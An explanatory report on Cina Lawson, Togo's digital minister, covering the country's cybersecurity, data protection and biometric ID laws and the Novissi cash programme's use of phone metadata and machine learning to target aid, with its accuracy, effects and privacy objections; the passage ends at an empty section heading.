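# Cina Lawson on AI adoption and governance in African states

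## Who is Cina Lawson, and what did her ministry build before it turned to AI?

Cina Lawson is a Togolese politician who has run her country's digital ministry, under several names, since May 2010. Togo is a West African country of about eight million people between Ghana and Benin. Faure Gnassingbé has led it since 2005, first as president and since May 2025 as head of government under a new parliamentary constitution. Outside Togo, Lawson is best known for Novissi, a programme that paid people during the pandemic through mobile money, a phone account that works without a bank. By then she had been a minister for ten years and had worked mostly on networks and laws.

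She studied at Sciences Po in Paris and took a master's degree in public policy at Harvard's Kennedy School. She began her career at the World Bank in Washington, where she helped governments in emerging markets reform their regulation, according to *H.E. Cina Lawson*, a biography from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency. She then worked in Paris for the telecoms equipment maker Alcatel-Lucent, and in New York for the French operator Orange as a manager of corporate strategy and business development. She later negotiated with such companies on behalf of the state.

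Prime Minister Gilbert Houngbo brought her into government as Minister of Posts and Telecommunications on 28 May 2010. Her title changed to Minister of Posts and Digital Economy in September 2013, gained "Technological Innovation" in January 2019, and became Minister of Digital Economy and Digital Transformation in October 2020. Her current title, Minister of Public Service Efficiency and Digital Transformation, dates from a decree of 8 October 2025. Gnassingbé used that decree to form the first government under the new constitution (WAVN, *Togo Unveils First Government Under New Parliamentary System*; APAnews, *First government of Togo's Fifth Republic unveiled*). This title shifts the emphasis from the digital sector to the state's dealings with the public.

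The ITU biography credits her leadership with raising mobile phone penetration from 33% in 2010 to 78% in 2021, mobile internet from 1% to 74%, and mobile money use from 1% in 2013 to 57% in 2021. These figures come from an official biography, and we can't tell from them how much of the rise was due to her policies and how much to the spread of cheap phones across the region. The rise in mobile money use matters for what came later, because a government can hardly pay people by phone if few of them have used a phone account.

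### Three laws and their enforcers

The République togolaise's *Loi n° 2018-026 sur la cybersécurité et la lutte contre la cybercriminalité* (2018) came first, in December 2018. It mainly requires "operators of essential services" to follow security rules for their networks and information systems. These operators are public or private bodies whose interruption would seriously hurt society or the economy. The law also created a regulator, the Agence nationale de la cybersécurité (ANCy), which designates the operators, sets the rules, audits compliance and can fine operators that break them. ANCy answers to both the security ministry, which is the lead authority on cybersecurity, and Lawson's ministry, which is its partner. But the digital minister controls spending from a "digital sovereignty fund" that helps finance the work.

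Much of the text is criminal law. Unauthorised access to a computer system carries six months to two years in prison, a fine of 5 to 20 million CFA francs (roughly €7,600 to €30,500), or both. Tampering with the state's data carries 20 to 30 years. Anyone who spreads false information online suggesting an attack, damage or some other emergency risks one to three years. So the statute protects hospitals and banks from intruders, but it also lets prosecutors charge people over some of what they post, and the phrase "any other emergency situation" is broad.

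Putting the law into effect took longer. Version 1.0 of the République togolaise's *Règles de cybersécurité* (2022) appeared three and a half years after the statute. The police, the gendarmerie and ANCy shared responsibility for pursuing cybercrime, and observers complained of laborious investigations and poor cooperation between services, according to Togo First's *Togo to set up single center to fight cybercrime*. The government responded in its strategy for 2024 to 2028 with a plan to replace that arrangement with a single body.

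The second law, *Loi n° 2019-014 relative à la protection des données à caractère personnel* (Journal officiel de la République togolaise, 2019), dates from 29 October 2019. It requires anyone who processes personal data to have the person's consent or one of four other grounds. One of these is a task in the public interest or the exercise of public authority, which gives ministries considerable freedom to process data without consent. Some kinds of processing need prior authorisation from a new regulator, the IPDCP (Instance de protection des données à caractère personnel), including any use of biometric data or a national identification number, and the linking of separate databases. If the IPDCP doesn't reply within the time limit, the applicant may treat the request as approved. Article 27 forbids decisions with legal effects for a person that rest solely on automated profiling, which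 is clearly relevant to any programme that selects people by algorithm.

The IPDCP is independent in law. Its ten board members serve fixed terms, the government cannot remove them, and none may be a minister or run a technology company. But the president of the republic names three of the ten and picks the chair from the members, the director of ANCy has a seat, and a government commissioner attends every meeting without a vote. The regulator can fine an organisation up to 100 million CFA francs (about €150,000) for ignoring a formal notice. In urgent cases it can also suspend processing for three months and impose daily penalties, though the daily penalties don't apply to processing by the state.

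All this depended on the regulator, the IPDCP, which did no public work for more than five years. The law gave public bodies two years to comply, which ran out in late 2021. Data Protection Africa's *Togolese Republic*, a summary of the legislation, noted that the IPDCP had "yet to be established". It officially launched on 28 March 2025, as Bruce reported in *Togo* (2025), and an awareness campaign began four days later. According to Jumelages-Partenariats' *Togo/ Digital* (2025), it became operational a few months before the launch, which shortens the gap only slightly. All of Novissi, including its use of phone records, took place during that gap. A year after the launch, the IPDCP began requiring individuals, businesses and government agencies to register their surveillance cameras online, according to Togo First's *Togo adds video surveillance registration to public services platform*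 (2026). Its chair, Lieutenant Colonel Bédiani Béléi, announced the requirement.

The third law, no. 2020-009 of 10 September 2020, covers the biometric identification of individuals. Parliament amended it in 2022 to empower the national identification agency, ANID, to collect the demographic and biometric data for a central identity database. The 2019 law provides a check on ANID, which runs the system, because a biometric national number falls under two of the categories that require the IPDCP's authorisation.

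### Why security came first

Lawson described this sequence herself in the Global Economic Governance Programme's *Cina Lawson*, an interview for an Oxford research project on how African governments negotiate digital deals. The interview is undated but most likely dates from 2022 or 2023, because she speaks of the Equiano internet cable's landing in March 2022 as past and its activation as still to come, and the introduction gives the title she held until October 2025.

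Lawson gives cybercrime as the reason. She says studies had shown its growing impact, and the government had an urgent duty to protect people and businesses as they moved online. A strategy came in 2018, followed by the laws and decrees, and then ANCy in 2019. She gives no comparable reason for the data protection law. When the interviewer asked about data protection, technology transfer and local employment, she talked about execution, training and hiring. The interview does not mention artificial intelligence.

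Her comments on the identity law are similar. When parliament amended it, she said the new text would help with digital transformation, security challenges and cybercrime, according to Biometric Update's *Togo amends law on biometric identification to advance digital ID ambitions*. The three laws may well serve as foundations for AI, but these statements are not evidence that she planned them that way. The timing of the institutions fits her stated priorities better than it fits a plan for AI. Togo had a cybersecurity agency, and a company to do its technical work, within a year of the first law, while the data regulator took over five years to open.

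### Joint ventures and vendors

That company is Cyber Defense Africa (CDA), Lawson's favourite example of how to buy technology. ANCy quickly needed a team to respond to attacks and a centre to watch networks for them, but Togo lacked the specialists. Lawson told the Global Economic Governance Programme that buying equipment and training courses would not have been enough, because running a service is a separate skill that takes practice. So in 2019 the government set up CDA as a joint venture with Asseco, a Polish software group. Asseco took a minority stake and got a say in choosing the chief executive, along with a ten-year mandate to train an all-Togolese technical team. The reasoning is that a partner that has invested its own money in the company loses if the service is bad. She also says openly that Asseco's name, and clients such as NATO, brought credibility that a new Togolese agency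 did not have.

Some of the legal work also came from abroad. The American law firm Jones Day reviewed the draft law for Lawson's ministry, drafted decrees on essential infrastructure and the legal interception of communications, and helped negotiate the contract under which ANCy delegates its core services, according to the firm's *Government of the Republic of Togo develops cybersecurity framework* (2019). CDA's customers under that contract are government bodies and the operators of essential services. The state writes the security rules, owns most of the company that helps others meet them, and is one of the company's main clients. Lawson presents this as an alignment of interests. It also means that CDA's own regulator would find it awkward to punish the company for a failure.

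Lawson used the same model, with the shares reversed, for Equiano, a Google cable running from Portugal to South Africa. CSquared, a private wholesale network company, holds 56% of the venture that operates the cable's landing in Togo, and a state company holds 44%. She wanted the price of home fibre to fall by about 70%. Her principle for such deals is that "whoever operates the service should have a stake in the asset", and she gives the same answer when the interviewer asks about China. She says African countries could not have built their networks without the money and expertise that Chinese firms brought. But Togo prefers partners who share the risk of running a service, and it will work with partners from any country that has the skills and the finance.

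For software, her safeguard is different: to use open-source technology "whenever possible to avoid vendor lock-in". For its biometric ID, Togo adopted MOSIP, an open-source identity platform from a research institute in Bangalore, under a 2021 agreement. The MOSIP team promised technology, training and support, according to Biometric Update's *Togo signs MoU to establish MOSIP digital identity system*. But IDEMIA's *Creating the bridge between physical ID documents and governmental eServices* describes how the French companies IDEMIA and Atos would design, build, test and run a turnkey system on top of that platform. Their share includes the core biometric system, the private cloud and the enrolment kits. The open-source platform should make it easier to change supplier one day, but for now Togo still depends on the firms that handle the fingerprints and iris scans.

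Her remedy for that kind of dependence is to train Togolese staff. In the ID contract, she says, the government demanded a roadmap for knowledge transfer. The contractor had to write job descriptions for the Togolese staff who would shadow its own, and help choose them. The trainees must then pass tests on every component of the project and earn an internationally recognised certificate. Lawson also wants partners to hire Togolese managers or, where they cannot find one, to train somebody to take over within two or three years. These requirements are more specific than most ministerial talk about capacity building, and they can be checked. But Lawson does not say how many trainees have passed, so for now her account is evidence of what she asks for in a contract but not of what Togo has gained from one.

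### Biometric ID, social registry and portal in 2026

The ID project, e-ID Togo, gives every citizen and resident a unique number tied to their face, fingerprints and irises. Togo needed it because fewer than 15% of people held a national identity card, according to APAnews' *Togo biometric registration exercise reaches Zio prefecture*, which puts the World Bank's funding at $72 million.

The biometric ID campaign ran late. In August 2023 ANID announced that a seven-month national campaign would start that October, according to We Are Tech Africa's *Togo Will Launch Biometric ID Campaign in October* (2023). A year after the planned start, supervisors were still in training and ANID had announced no date for enrolment, Biometric Update's *Togo trains personnel for WURI digital ID project enrollment, supervision* reported. Enrolment eventually went ahead region by region. A presentation for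 ID4Africa, an organisation that promotes digital identity in Africa, put the operation at 1,000 kits and 4,000 agents.

The published totals do not fully agree. Biometric Update's *Togo issues 6M unique numbers as MOSIP-based digital ID project progresses* cites government figures showing that over six million numbers had been issued by December 2025. Nine months later, although enrolment had continued to spread through the country, the state news site Togonews again gave "more than 6 million" registered. That September report, carried in allAfrica's *Togo* (2026), said that only the Kara region remained to be covered and that nearly everyone already had a card. In October, another Togonews report, also carried by allAfrica under the title *Togo* (2026), counted about 5.9 million cards produced and 4.72 million handed out, which leaves one in five undelivered. By early December the registered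 total was 6.9 million, according to allAfrica's *Niger* (2026), which describes a week-long visit by Niger's identification agency to learn from Togo.

All of these figures come from the government. By the latest count of each, about 86% of the population has registered and, as of October, a little under 60% had a card. That is a real achievement for a country that started below 15%, though the results are much less clear-cut than the September announcement suggested.

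The social registry, a database of households' living conditions that the state can use to decide who gets aid, is much further behind. Gnassingbé said in 2023 that he wanted one so that the government could "know our population very well", with the biometric census as a step towards it, according to Biometric Update's *Togo preparing census to issues biometric ID cards for social protection*. Lawson told the Global Economic Governance Programme that her team was working on it and looking to Latin America and the Middle East for models. No announcement of a working registry had surfaced by early December 2026. The card campaign cannot replace a registry, because an ID number identifies a person but does not show whether they are poor.

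The online portal, Service Public, works, and the Togo Digital Agency, which Lawson launched in 2021, keeps adding procedures to it, including the camera register in March 2026. The government aimed to digitise 75% of public services by the end of 2025. But in November 2025 the agency was only starting on the energy ministry, with three more ministries to follow, according to Togo First's *Togo Begins Digital Overhaul of Energy Ministry's Services*, so it is doubtful that the state met its deadline. Lawson said that "interacting with the state can be challenging for citizens" and that the aim was to simplify procedures. CDA is responsible for securing the networks and applications behind them.

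## How did Togo use machine learning to choose who received pandemic aid, and how well did it work?

Togo had no social registry when Covid-19 arrived in March 2020, and its last census, from 2011, held no information on household wealth. Lockdowns stopped many people from earning, so Lawson's ministry built Novissi ("solidarity" in Ewé) to pay them quickly without meeting them in person. The programme ran in four rounds under different rules, and Togo used machine learning to choose recipients in only one of them.

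### Four rounds of payments

The lockdown round began on 8 April 2020. Lawson and Shegun Bakari, an adviser to the president, led a small team that built the platform in about ten days, as Debenedetti (2021) recounts in *Togo's Novissi Cash Transfer*, a case study for the research non-profit Innovations for Poverty Action. The team relied on the voter roll, which listed each voter's home area and declared occupation. The roll covered about 3.6 million people, or 87% of adults by the electoral commission's count.

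Applicants dialled a short code, which worked on any basic phone, and typed in their voter card number. If the voter roll showed that they lived in an area under lockdown and had an informal occupation, such as hairdresser, street vendor or taxi driver, the money went to their mobile money account. A clerk could have applied this rule by hand. Lists of voters still hung at some polling stations, so applicants also had to enter a security number that appears only on the card. About four million registration attempts crashed the platform on its first day.

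Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*, give the number of recipients in each round:

| Round | Who qualified | Payment | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to August 2020 | Informal workers in areas under lockdown, mostly Greater Lomé | Monthly for three months: 12,250 CFA francs (about $22) for women, 10,500 for men | 567,002 |
| August 2020 | All adults except civil servants in the canton of Soudou | Similar amounts for three months | 5,850 |
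| November 2020 to August 2021 | Phone users with the lowest predicted living standards in the poorest cantons | Monthly for five months: 8,620 CFA francs (about $15.50) for women, 7,450 for men | 138,589 |
| February 2021 | Residents of the northern Savanes region | One payment of $8 to $10 | 244,302 |

A national solidarity fund paid for most of the lockdown round, and the French Development Agency added €3 million. GiveDirectly, an American charity that gives cash to poor people, financed and distributed the round that began in November 2020.

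Published totals for Novissi differ because they count different things. Figures of about 567,000 cover only the lockdown round. Debenedetti's total of 819,972, from March 2021, is within 3,000 of the sum of the three rounds without GiveDirectly, so it probably leaves out the charity's recipients. *Lessons from Togo on using technology to improve lives* (Cheney, 2023) gives the largest total, 920,000 people, or a quarter of adults. The four rounds add up to about 956,000, and the most likely reason for the gap is that some people in Savanes received both the regional payment and GiveDirectly's.

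Debenedetti reports that $23.9 million had been paid out by March 2021, and *Access to Cash*, a data.org case study, puts GiveDirectly's payments at $10 million. These add up to the $33.9 million that the World Bank gives as Novissi's total cost. On these figures, machine learning chose about 15% of the recipients, who received roughly 30% of the money.

Accounts also differ on the number of cantons, but only because the GiveDirectly round expanded from the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons to the poorest 200. The research on accuracy and effects covers the first 100.

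### From satellite images to a text message

The government asked researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, and other universities to find the poorest cantons, and then the poorest phone users within them. The researchers designed the selection method with the government. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, published in *Nature*.

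They used satellite images to choose the cantons. An existing public dataset estimated the relative wealth of each 2.4 km by 2.4 km square of Togo. Its makers had trained a model on household surveys from neighbouring countries to predict a place's wealth from how it looks from above. The researchers averaged the estimates within each canton, giving more weight to more populated squares, and ranked the cantons. The resulting map was informative but rough. Its correlation with household consumption in a national survey was 0.57, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

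To find poor individuals, the team first needed examples of people whose living standards it knew. Togo's statistics institute, INSEED, interviewed phone users in the chosen areas over two weeks in September 2020 and got 8,915 usable responses. The standard measure of living standards is consumption, meaning everything a household eats, buys and uses, but measuring it takes hours of questions about more than 200 items. The interviewers instead used a proxy means test, which estimated consumption from 12 facts about a household's possessions and family circumstances. The researchers had worked out how much weight to give each fact using a face-to-face survey of 6,171 households conducted in 2018 and 2019.

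Togo's two mobile operators supplied phone metadata for March to September 2020, covering who called or texted whom, when, for how long and through which mast, and also data use and mobile money transactions. The researchers replaced phone numbers with codes and turned each subscriber's records into around a thousand numerical features, such as the number of contacts, the share of calls at night and the number of places visited. They then trained a model on survey respondents to predict the proxy means test from these features. They used gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones.

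The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the survey estimates. Much of this came from geography, since a model using only the features that recorded where people made their calls had a correlation of 0.35.

The team then applied the model to 5.7 million subscribers, most of whom nobody had interviewed, according to the World Bank's *Prioritizing the poorest and most vulnerable in West Africa* (2021). GiveDirectly and the government had money for roughly 57,000 of the 580,000 people in the 100 cantons, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Impacts of Targeted Covid-19 Cash Transfers in Togo*. This budget limited aid to the poorest 29% of those expected to register, whose predicted consumption was below about $1.25 a day.

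Text messages, radio advertisements and small field teams encouraged people to apply. Applicants had to dial the short code and enter a voter card number from an eligible canton. The system then checked their phone's poverty score and, if it was low enough, sent the first payment by mobile money.

### How often the list was wrong

The exclusion error is the share of poor people left off the list, and the inclusion error is the share of people on the list who are not poor. If 100 people apply for 30 places and the list includes only 15 of the 30 poorest, the exclusion error is 50%. The other 15 places go to people who are not among the 30 poorest, so the inclusion error is also 50%. The two errors are equal whenever the number of places matches the number of poor people, as it did in the *Nature* paper's tests.

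A random list would include about 9 of the 30 poorest applicants, for an exclusion error of 70%. That result is a better baseline than zero. It also shows why overall accuracy makes a list look better than it is. The list in the example puts 70 of the 100 applicants in the right group even though it misses half of the poor, and a random list would put about 58 in the right group.

Aiken and colleagues tested the phone method in two settings. One was the actual programme in the 100 poorest cantons, with the proxy means test as the measure of who was truly poor. The other was a simulated national programme, where the 2018–2019 survey provided real consumption data. The exclusion errors were:

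| Method | 100 poorest cantons | Simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone metadata with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers, as in the lockdown round | 78% | 76% |
| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
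| Registry with an index of possessions | 70% | 46% |
| Registry with a ten-question poverty score | no data | 40% |
| Registry with a proxy means test | no data | 37% |

The government's realistic alternative was to pay everyone in the poorest places. The paper's main result is that the phone method cut exclusion errors by 4–21% compared with that approach. These are relative reductions. Errors fell from 67% to 53% in the actual programme (21%) and from 52% to 50% in the national simulation (4%). Of the 30 poorest applicants in the actual programme, the phone method would find about 14, targeting by prefecture about 12, and targeting by canton about 10. The phone method was the best option available to the government for this programme, but it still missed more than half of the people it was meant to find.

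A full social registry would have done better than phone data. In the national simulation, the phone method's exclusion errors were 9–35% (4 to 13 percentage points) higher than the three registry methods' errors. A proxy means test would have found about 19 of the 30 poorest, against 15 for phone data. This somewhat overstates the advantage, because the researchers built and tested the proxy means test on the same survey, and such tests become less accurate with age. The 70% for the index of possessions in the poorest cantons is a weak guide to what a registry could do there, because the index depended mainly on whether people had a toilet, a radio or a motorcycle.

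The informal-worker rule did worse than a lottery at finding the poorest, but it was meant to help people whom the lockdown had put out of work, many of whom lived in the capital. In the national simulation, paying farm workers first did slightly better than machine learning. The algorithm was most useful in the poorest cantons, where neighbours have similar jobs and a rule based on place or occupation can't be used to distinguish between them.

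The 53% should also be treated with caution because the proxy means test used as the ground truth explains only about 48% of the variation in consumption nationally, and a version built for rural areas explained just 17%. The test also includes a household's prefecture among its 12 facts, which helps the prefecture method in the comparison. It probably helps the phone model too, since the places people called from were among that model's strongest inputs.

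The errors in the table also cover only people with phones and only the final step of selection. About 40% of eligible people tried to register. Of everyone who tried, 72% succeeded, after four attempts on average. Among poor people who had a voter card and completed registration, the model correctly selected 61%. Some of the people the algorithm would have wrongly rejected never applied.

### What the money did for recipients

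A randomised trial of the payments' effects covered all 49,083 people who registered between November 2020 and January 2021 and met the conditions. The researchers randomly assigned 27,673 of them to receive five monthly payments straight away. The other 21,410 received the same total from June 2021, without being told in advance. In May 2021, before the second group was paid, interviewers carried out a phone survey without knowing which group each person was in. The survey produced 9,511 usable responses, from 39% of the numbers called.

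Aiken and colleagues found small improvements in food security (0.06 standard deviations) and mental health (0.07). If the scores follow a bell curve, that moves a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Recipients' perceived economic status rose by 0.04, but the evidence for that gain is weak after adjusting for the seven outcomes tested. They found no clear effect on financial health or access to health care, and no sign that recipients worked less.

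J-PAL, a research network that specialises in such trials, also lists financial inclusion among the gains in its summary, *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys*. But the 2023 working paper estimates the effect on financial inclusion at 0.007 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The effects were modest, as one would expect from payments of $13 to $15.50 a month. The working paper cites a Kenyan programme that gave people several hundred dollars or more and improved food security by 0.26 standard deviations. In Togo, food security and mental health improved more in Savanes than elsewhere, and the researchers could not explain why. The trial is good evidence that the cash helped recipients, but it can't show whether the algorithm chose the right people, because everyone in both groups had already passed the cut-off.

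The researchers also checked whether phone data could have replaced the survey. They trained one set of models on interviews from before the payments and another on interviews from afterwards, and used each to predict how recipients and non-recipients were doing. For food security, where the survey showed a gain of 0.064, the phone-based estimates were −0.003 and 0.005. The second set detected a small gain in mental health, but most of the estimates were close to zero.

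A further test helps explain this failure. The team trained a model to identify who had received the cash from their calls, texts and data use, and it did barely better than chance. When they added mobile money records, which show the payments themselves, it was almost perfect. So the software worked, but a small payment hardly changes how people use their phones.

Phone data can separate people who have long been poor from those who are better off, but they are bad at showing who went hungry this month, which matters particularly for emergency aid. The method suited Novissi's rural round because that round aimed to reach the poorest. The *Nature* paper suggests that similar models might one day find the people whose consumption has fallen most in a crisis, but the trial's results make that look difficult.

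### How quickly the predictions go out of date

The phone survey finished just before the GiveDirectly round began, which was the best timing for accuracy. To test the effect of delay, Aiken and colleagues repeated the selection with the 2018–2019 survey and 2019 phone records. The share of selected people who were truly poor fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, nearly as much as the phone method had gained over selecting people by location. Of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey, 21% had not been on the network in 2019, so a list made that year would have had no scores for them.

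In a second measurement, from the trial, a model trained on September 2020 interviews explained 3.0% of the variation in the proxy means test among participants by the following spring, while a newly trained model explained 4.9%. Both figures are low because all the participants were poor, but the older model had lost over a third of its explanatory power in about nine months.

More recent work has not settled how fast this happens. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) compared Togo with Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire and Malawi, but it used only one wave of surveys from each country and left change over time to future research. Its other results are consistent with the trial's. Phone data predicted wealth much better than food security or mental health, and in Togo and Côte d'Ivoire the predictions were weaker within rural areas than across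 the whole country.

They also found that accuracy improves quickly up to about 1,000 or 2,000 interviews and slowly after that. Updating such a model may therefore not cost very much, though each update needs a new survey from the government and new records from the operators. Choosing interviewees strategically is unlikely to reduce the cost further. In *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?*, Soman, Aiken and colleagues (2022) simulated several selection strategies with Togolese data, and none beat picking people at random.

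### Lawson's account at Davos

Lawson described the program on a panel about technology in government at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 23 January 2025 (transcript in Digital Watch's *Governments, Rewired / Davos 2025*, 2025). She said the platform had paid a quarter of Togolese adults, and that people went from registration to payment in less than two minutes. Because the government did not know how long the pandemic would last, she said, it used AI to set priorities, using satellite images to locate the poorest people and phone metadata to identify them.

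Lawson's outline of the method is accurate, but she made it sound more complete than it was. She said the map showed "all the revenues earned by the Togolese", but it estimated the relative wealth of places. She also thought Togo might be the first country to distribute cash "based solely on artificial intelligence", but people had to apply and needed a voter card from the right canton. Most of the quarter of adults she mentioned qualified through rules that didn't use machine learning.

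Lawson said her team built the payment platform itself because public procurement was too slow to hire a company in time. Togo also lacked the data scientists and computing infrastructure for the AI work, so it sent data abroad for analysis, which had privacy implications. Some colleagues in government supported the project, she said, but others, whom she called "legacy people", distrusted the technology and feared it would fail. After President Gnassingbé backed the project and asked for speed, she said, "everybody was aligned".

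Lawson then said that World Bank money was helping to scale up the method, and that "all the social protection ministries within Togo are now implementing this methodology". The World Bank's *Togo's New Flagship Social Safety Net Program Receives $100 Million* (2023) announced financing for ASTRE, a programme to extend cash transfers to every household that Togo identifies as extremely poor. According to the bank's programme document, ASTRE draws on lessons from Novissi and an older safety-net project.

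There is much less evidence that ministries have adopted the AI targeting. In December 2025 the government began a nationwide scheme for 700,000 vulnerable households. Dossavi's *Togo Begins Nationwide Cash Transfer Scheme for 700,000 Vulnerable Households* reports that INSEED and ANADEB, the agency for grassroots development, identified the recipients using poverty indicators. According to Togo First's *After Lomé Launch, Togo Expands Cash Transfers Nationwide*, ANADEB said that the selection used census data and that staff had confirmed it through checks in more than 1,700 villages. Each household was to receive 25,000 CFA francs (about €38) by mobile money. Novissi also continued in some form, reaching more than 142,000 people in 2024–2025, according to Dossavi.

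Direct payment by phone has spread, but the largest scheme since Novissi appears to choose people by more traditional means, which may well be the right decision. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) used data from Togo and Bangladesh to compare the approaches. Proxy means tests were the most accurate, but phone-based targeting was better value when a programme's budget was small relative to the number of households it had to screen. GiveDirectly's round had money for about a tenth of the people in the cantons it covered, so it fits that description better than a permanent programme for every extremely poor household in the country would.

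## What are the objections to Togo's aid programme, and how has Lawson answered them?

Most objections to Novissi concern the people it missed, its use of phone records, the Togolese state's treatment of its critics, or how the money was accounted for. Lawson's known replies are short, so the best answer usually comes from her government or from the researchers who designed the selection method.

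### The people Novissi missed

Paying people by phone probably leaves out some of the poorest. Applicants needed a SIM card, a voter card and the use of a phone. Aiken and colleagues report in their *Nature* paper that 71% of rural men owned a phone in the national survey of 2018–2019, but only 33% of rural women did. Some people without a phone could borrow one, since 77% of rural households had at least one, and ownership had probably risen by the time of the GiveDirectly round. But households that gave the interviewers no phone number lived on an average of $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56 for those that gave one, though some may have had a phone and refused to share the number.

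Between 83% and 98% of adults had a voter card, depending on the estimate of the adult population. The government acknowledged that the voter roll was incomplete and that this shut out some marginalised people, according to Gay in *Closing the COVID Accountability Gap*, a brief for the International Budget Partnership, which promotes open public finances. The government's defence, that the roll held three times as many names as the national identity database, is a good one. The biometric ID campaign should eventually remove this barrier, though it won't help people without phones.

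Applicants in the rural round also needed a SIM that had made a call or sent a text between March and September 2020, because otherwise the model had no data to score. They may not have known about this condition. In November and December 2020, 27% of registrations came from SIMs with no such record, probably because people had bought a new SIM to apply or were using a spare one.

Phone sharing caused more trouble. In *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo*, Aiken, Thakur and Blumenstock (2022) found from operators' records that in October 2020, just before the rural round, 22% of SIMs in Togo made calls or sent texts from more than one SIM slot, and 7% of slots held more than one SIM. This method misses the simplest kind of sharing, passing round a phone with its SIM inside, and wrongly counts some people who only moved a SIM between two slots in their own phone. After allowing for how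 much people used their phones, rural SIMs were 10 percentage points more likely to be shared than urban ones. Devices linked to women were 1.8 points (17%) more likely to be shared than those linked to men, and people under 30 also shared more.

Each SIM could register only one voter card. This rule made it harder for one person to enroll many others and keep their money, but it also meant that two people sharing a SIM could not both apply. People who enrolled on a shared phone ran a higher risk of another user taking the payment. The phone-sharing study suggests paying for sharers to buy their own SIMs, which are cheap. But a new SIM had no call history and therefore no poverty score, so in a programme like the rural round this would work only if people got the SIMs months in advance.

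These barriers kept out more people than the algorithm did. By the end of 2020, only about 29% of registered voters in the 100 poorest cantons had registered for the programme, because most eligible people never tried and some who tried failed. A better model would not have helped the other 71%, though people who tried to register were somewhat poorer than average, which suggests that some of those who did not try needed the money less.

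### Accuracy by gender, ethnicity and region

In their *Nature* paper, Aiken and colleagues also checked whether the phone method treated some groups worse than others. They ranked households by predicted and by actual consumption, and looked for groups that the model consistently placed too high or too low. They found that the phone method was not systematically more likely to wrongly exclude women, and that differences between ethnic groups, religions and age groups were small. No method gave every group a share of aid that matched its share of the poor, and choosing people by place produced the largest mismatches.

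This is reassuring, but the test was narrow. It covered only households in the national survey that had given a working phone number. It also classified each household by the sex of its head, though the number may have belonged to someone else. The test therefore can't show how the model treated a poor woman in a household headed by a man, or a woman with no phone at all.

Registration data from the rural round give some reason for concern. Women made up 56% of those who registered in November and December 2020, but 50% of those who met the conditions on location and poverty. Among women's registrations, 26% qualified, compared with 32% of men's. The women who applied may have been less poor, but Aiken and colleagues mention another possibility in the phone-sharing study. In households with one phone, the man commonly owned it and registered his wife's voter card on it, because women received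 more money. The algorithm then based her score on a phone that was mainly his.

The government responded to gender inequality mainly by giving women larger payments. The extra money helped only women who had got past the earlier barriers. Gay reports that officials justified it by women's responsibility for children and elderly relatives, and that they also wanted to counter the gap in phone ownership. In the lockdown round, 65% of recipients were women.

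The researchers did not include region among the characteristics they checked. This is an important gap, because the model relied heavily on where people made their calls. When the government chose the 100 poorest cantons, it settled on that number partly to avoid concentrating too much on particular regions. That helps spread the selected cantons across regions, but it doesn't show whether a poor person in the north had the same chance of selection as an equally poor person in the south.

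I found no direct reply from Lawson to these points. Her statement in the *Nature* paper that Novissi was designed for the most vulnerable people does not address the people it missed.

### Phone records and consent

Togo's mobile operators supplied records for more than five million subscribers. The researchers obtained consent from the people they interviewed before linking their answers to their phone records, but the *Nature* paper does not describe seeking consent from the other subscribers. Togolese law allowed ministries to process data without consent for tasks in the public interest. The IPDCP, the regulator that should have supervised this processing, did not open until 2025.

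The main safeguards were therefore the researchers' own. They coded the phone numbers, kept the data on secure university servers, and limited access under a plan that an ethics committee at Berkeley had approved. That committee was doing part of the work of a Togolese authority that did not yet exist. The researchers acknowledge that it is often possible to identify some of the people in such coded data.

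*Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (Kahn, Pere and colleagues, 2024) centres on interviews with 32 people in three rural Togolese villages, two in the north and one in the south, between February and April 2023. In pilot interviews, some people had wrongly assumed that operators recorded the content of calls, so the team made picture cards to show what phone metadata includes. All 32 talked about what they considered private, 15 also discussed phone metadata, and 13 of those responded to four hypothetical government uses of it.

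The villagers worried mainly about their neighbours and families. Money was the most sensitive subject. Fourteen of the 32 spoke of shame if others learned they were struggling, and nine feared jealousy if others learned they were doing well. Of the 15 who discussed metadata, 11 said it could make them lose control of their own money, usually because a husband or wife would find out about the money. Most did not object to the government having the same information. One man explained that the government could not envy him, and several hoped it would help them if it knew they were poor.

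All 13 people who heard the scenarios approved of using phone metadata to give cash to the poorest, but rejected using it to force poor people to work or to punish those who did not practise a religion. Ten questioned its accuracy, and one woman pointed out that the money in a person's mobile account may belong to someone else. A 60-year-old man said that "he who has a phone has nowhere to hide". He was the only participant to express the fear of surveillance that is common among privacy scholars.

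These interviews are useful evidence of which harms people notice, but weak evidence that rural Togolese people trust the state with their data. The sample is small, and nobody in it had gone beyond middle school. Village development committees helped to recruit the participants, many interviews took place in public, and people often assumed at first that the researchers worked for Novissi, so they had reasons not to criticise the government. Two of the five researchers, Aiken and Blumenstock, had also helped to design the targeting. The participants were also approving of a scenario in 2023, which is different from having been asked in 2020.

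The study does identify a problem that encryption and secure servers can't solve. Relatives sharing a phone could see whether an applicant received aid, because Novissi texted rejected applicants that they were not eligible and paid the others through an account on the phone. Kahn and colleagues recommend designing screens and messages that do not reveal who receives aid, and legally limiting who may use the phone records and for how long.

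Lawson's clearest statement on privacy came at Davos in 2025, when she acknowledged that sending data abroad for analysis had privacy implications. She did not say what her ministry had done about them. A fuller answer is most likely to be in a discussion paper on Novissi that she wrote with three colleagues for the World Bank in 2023.

### Surveillance and internet shutdowns

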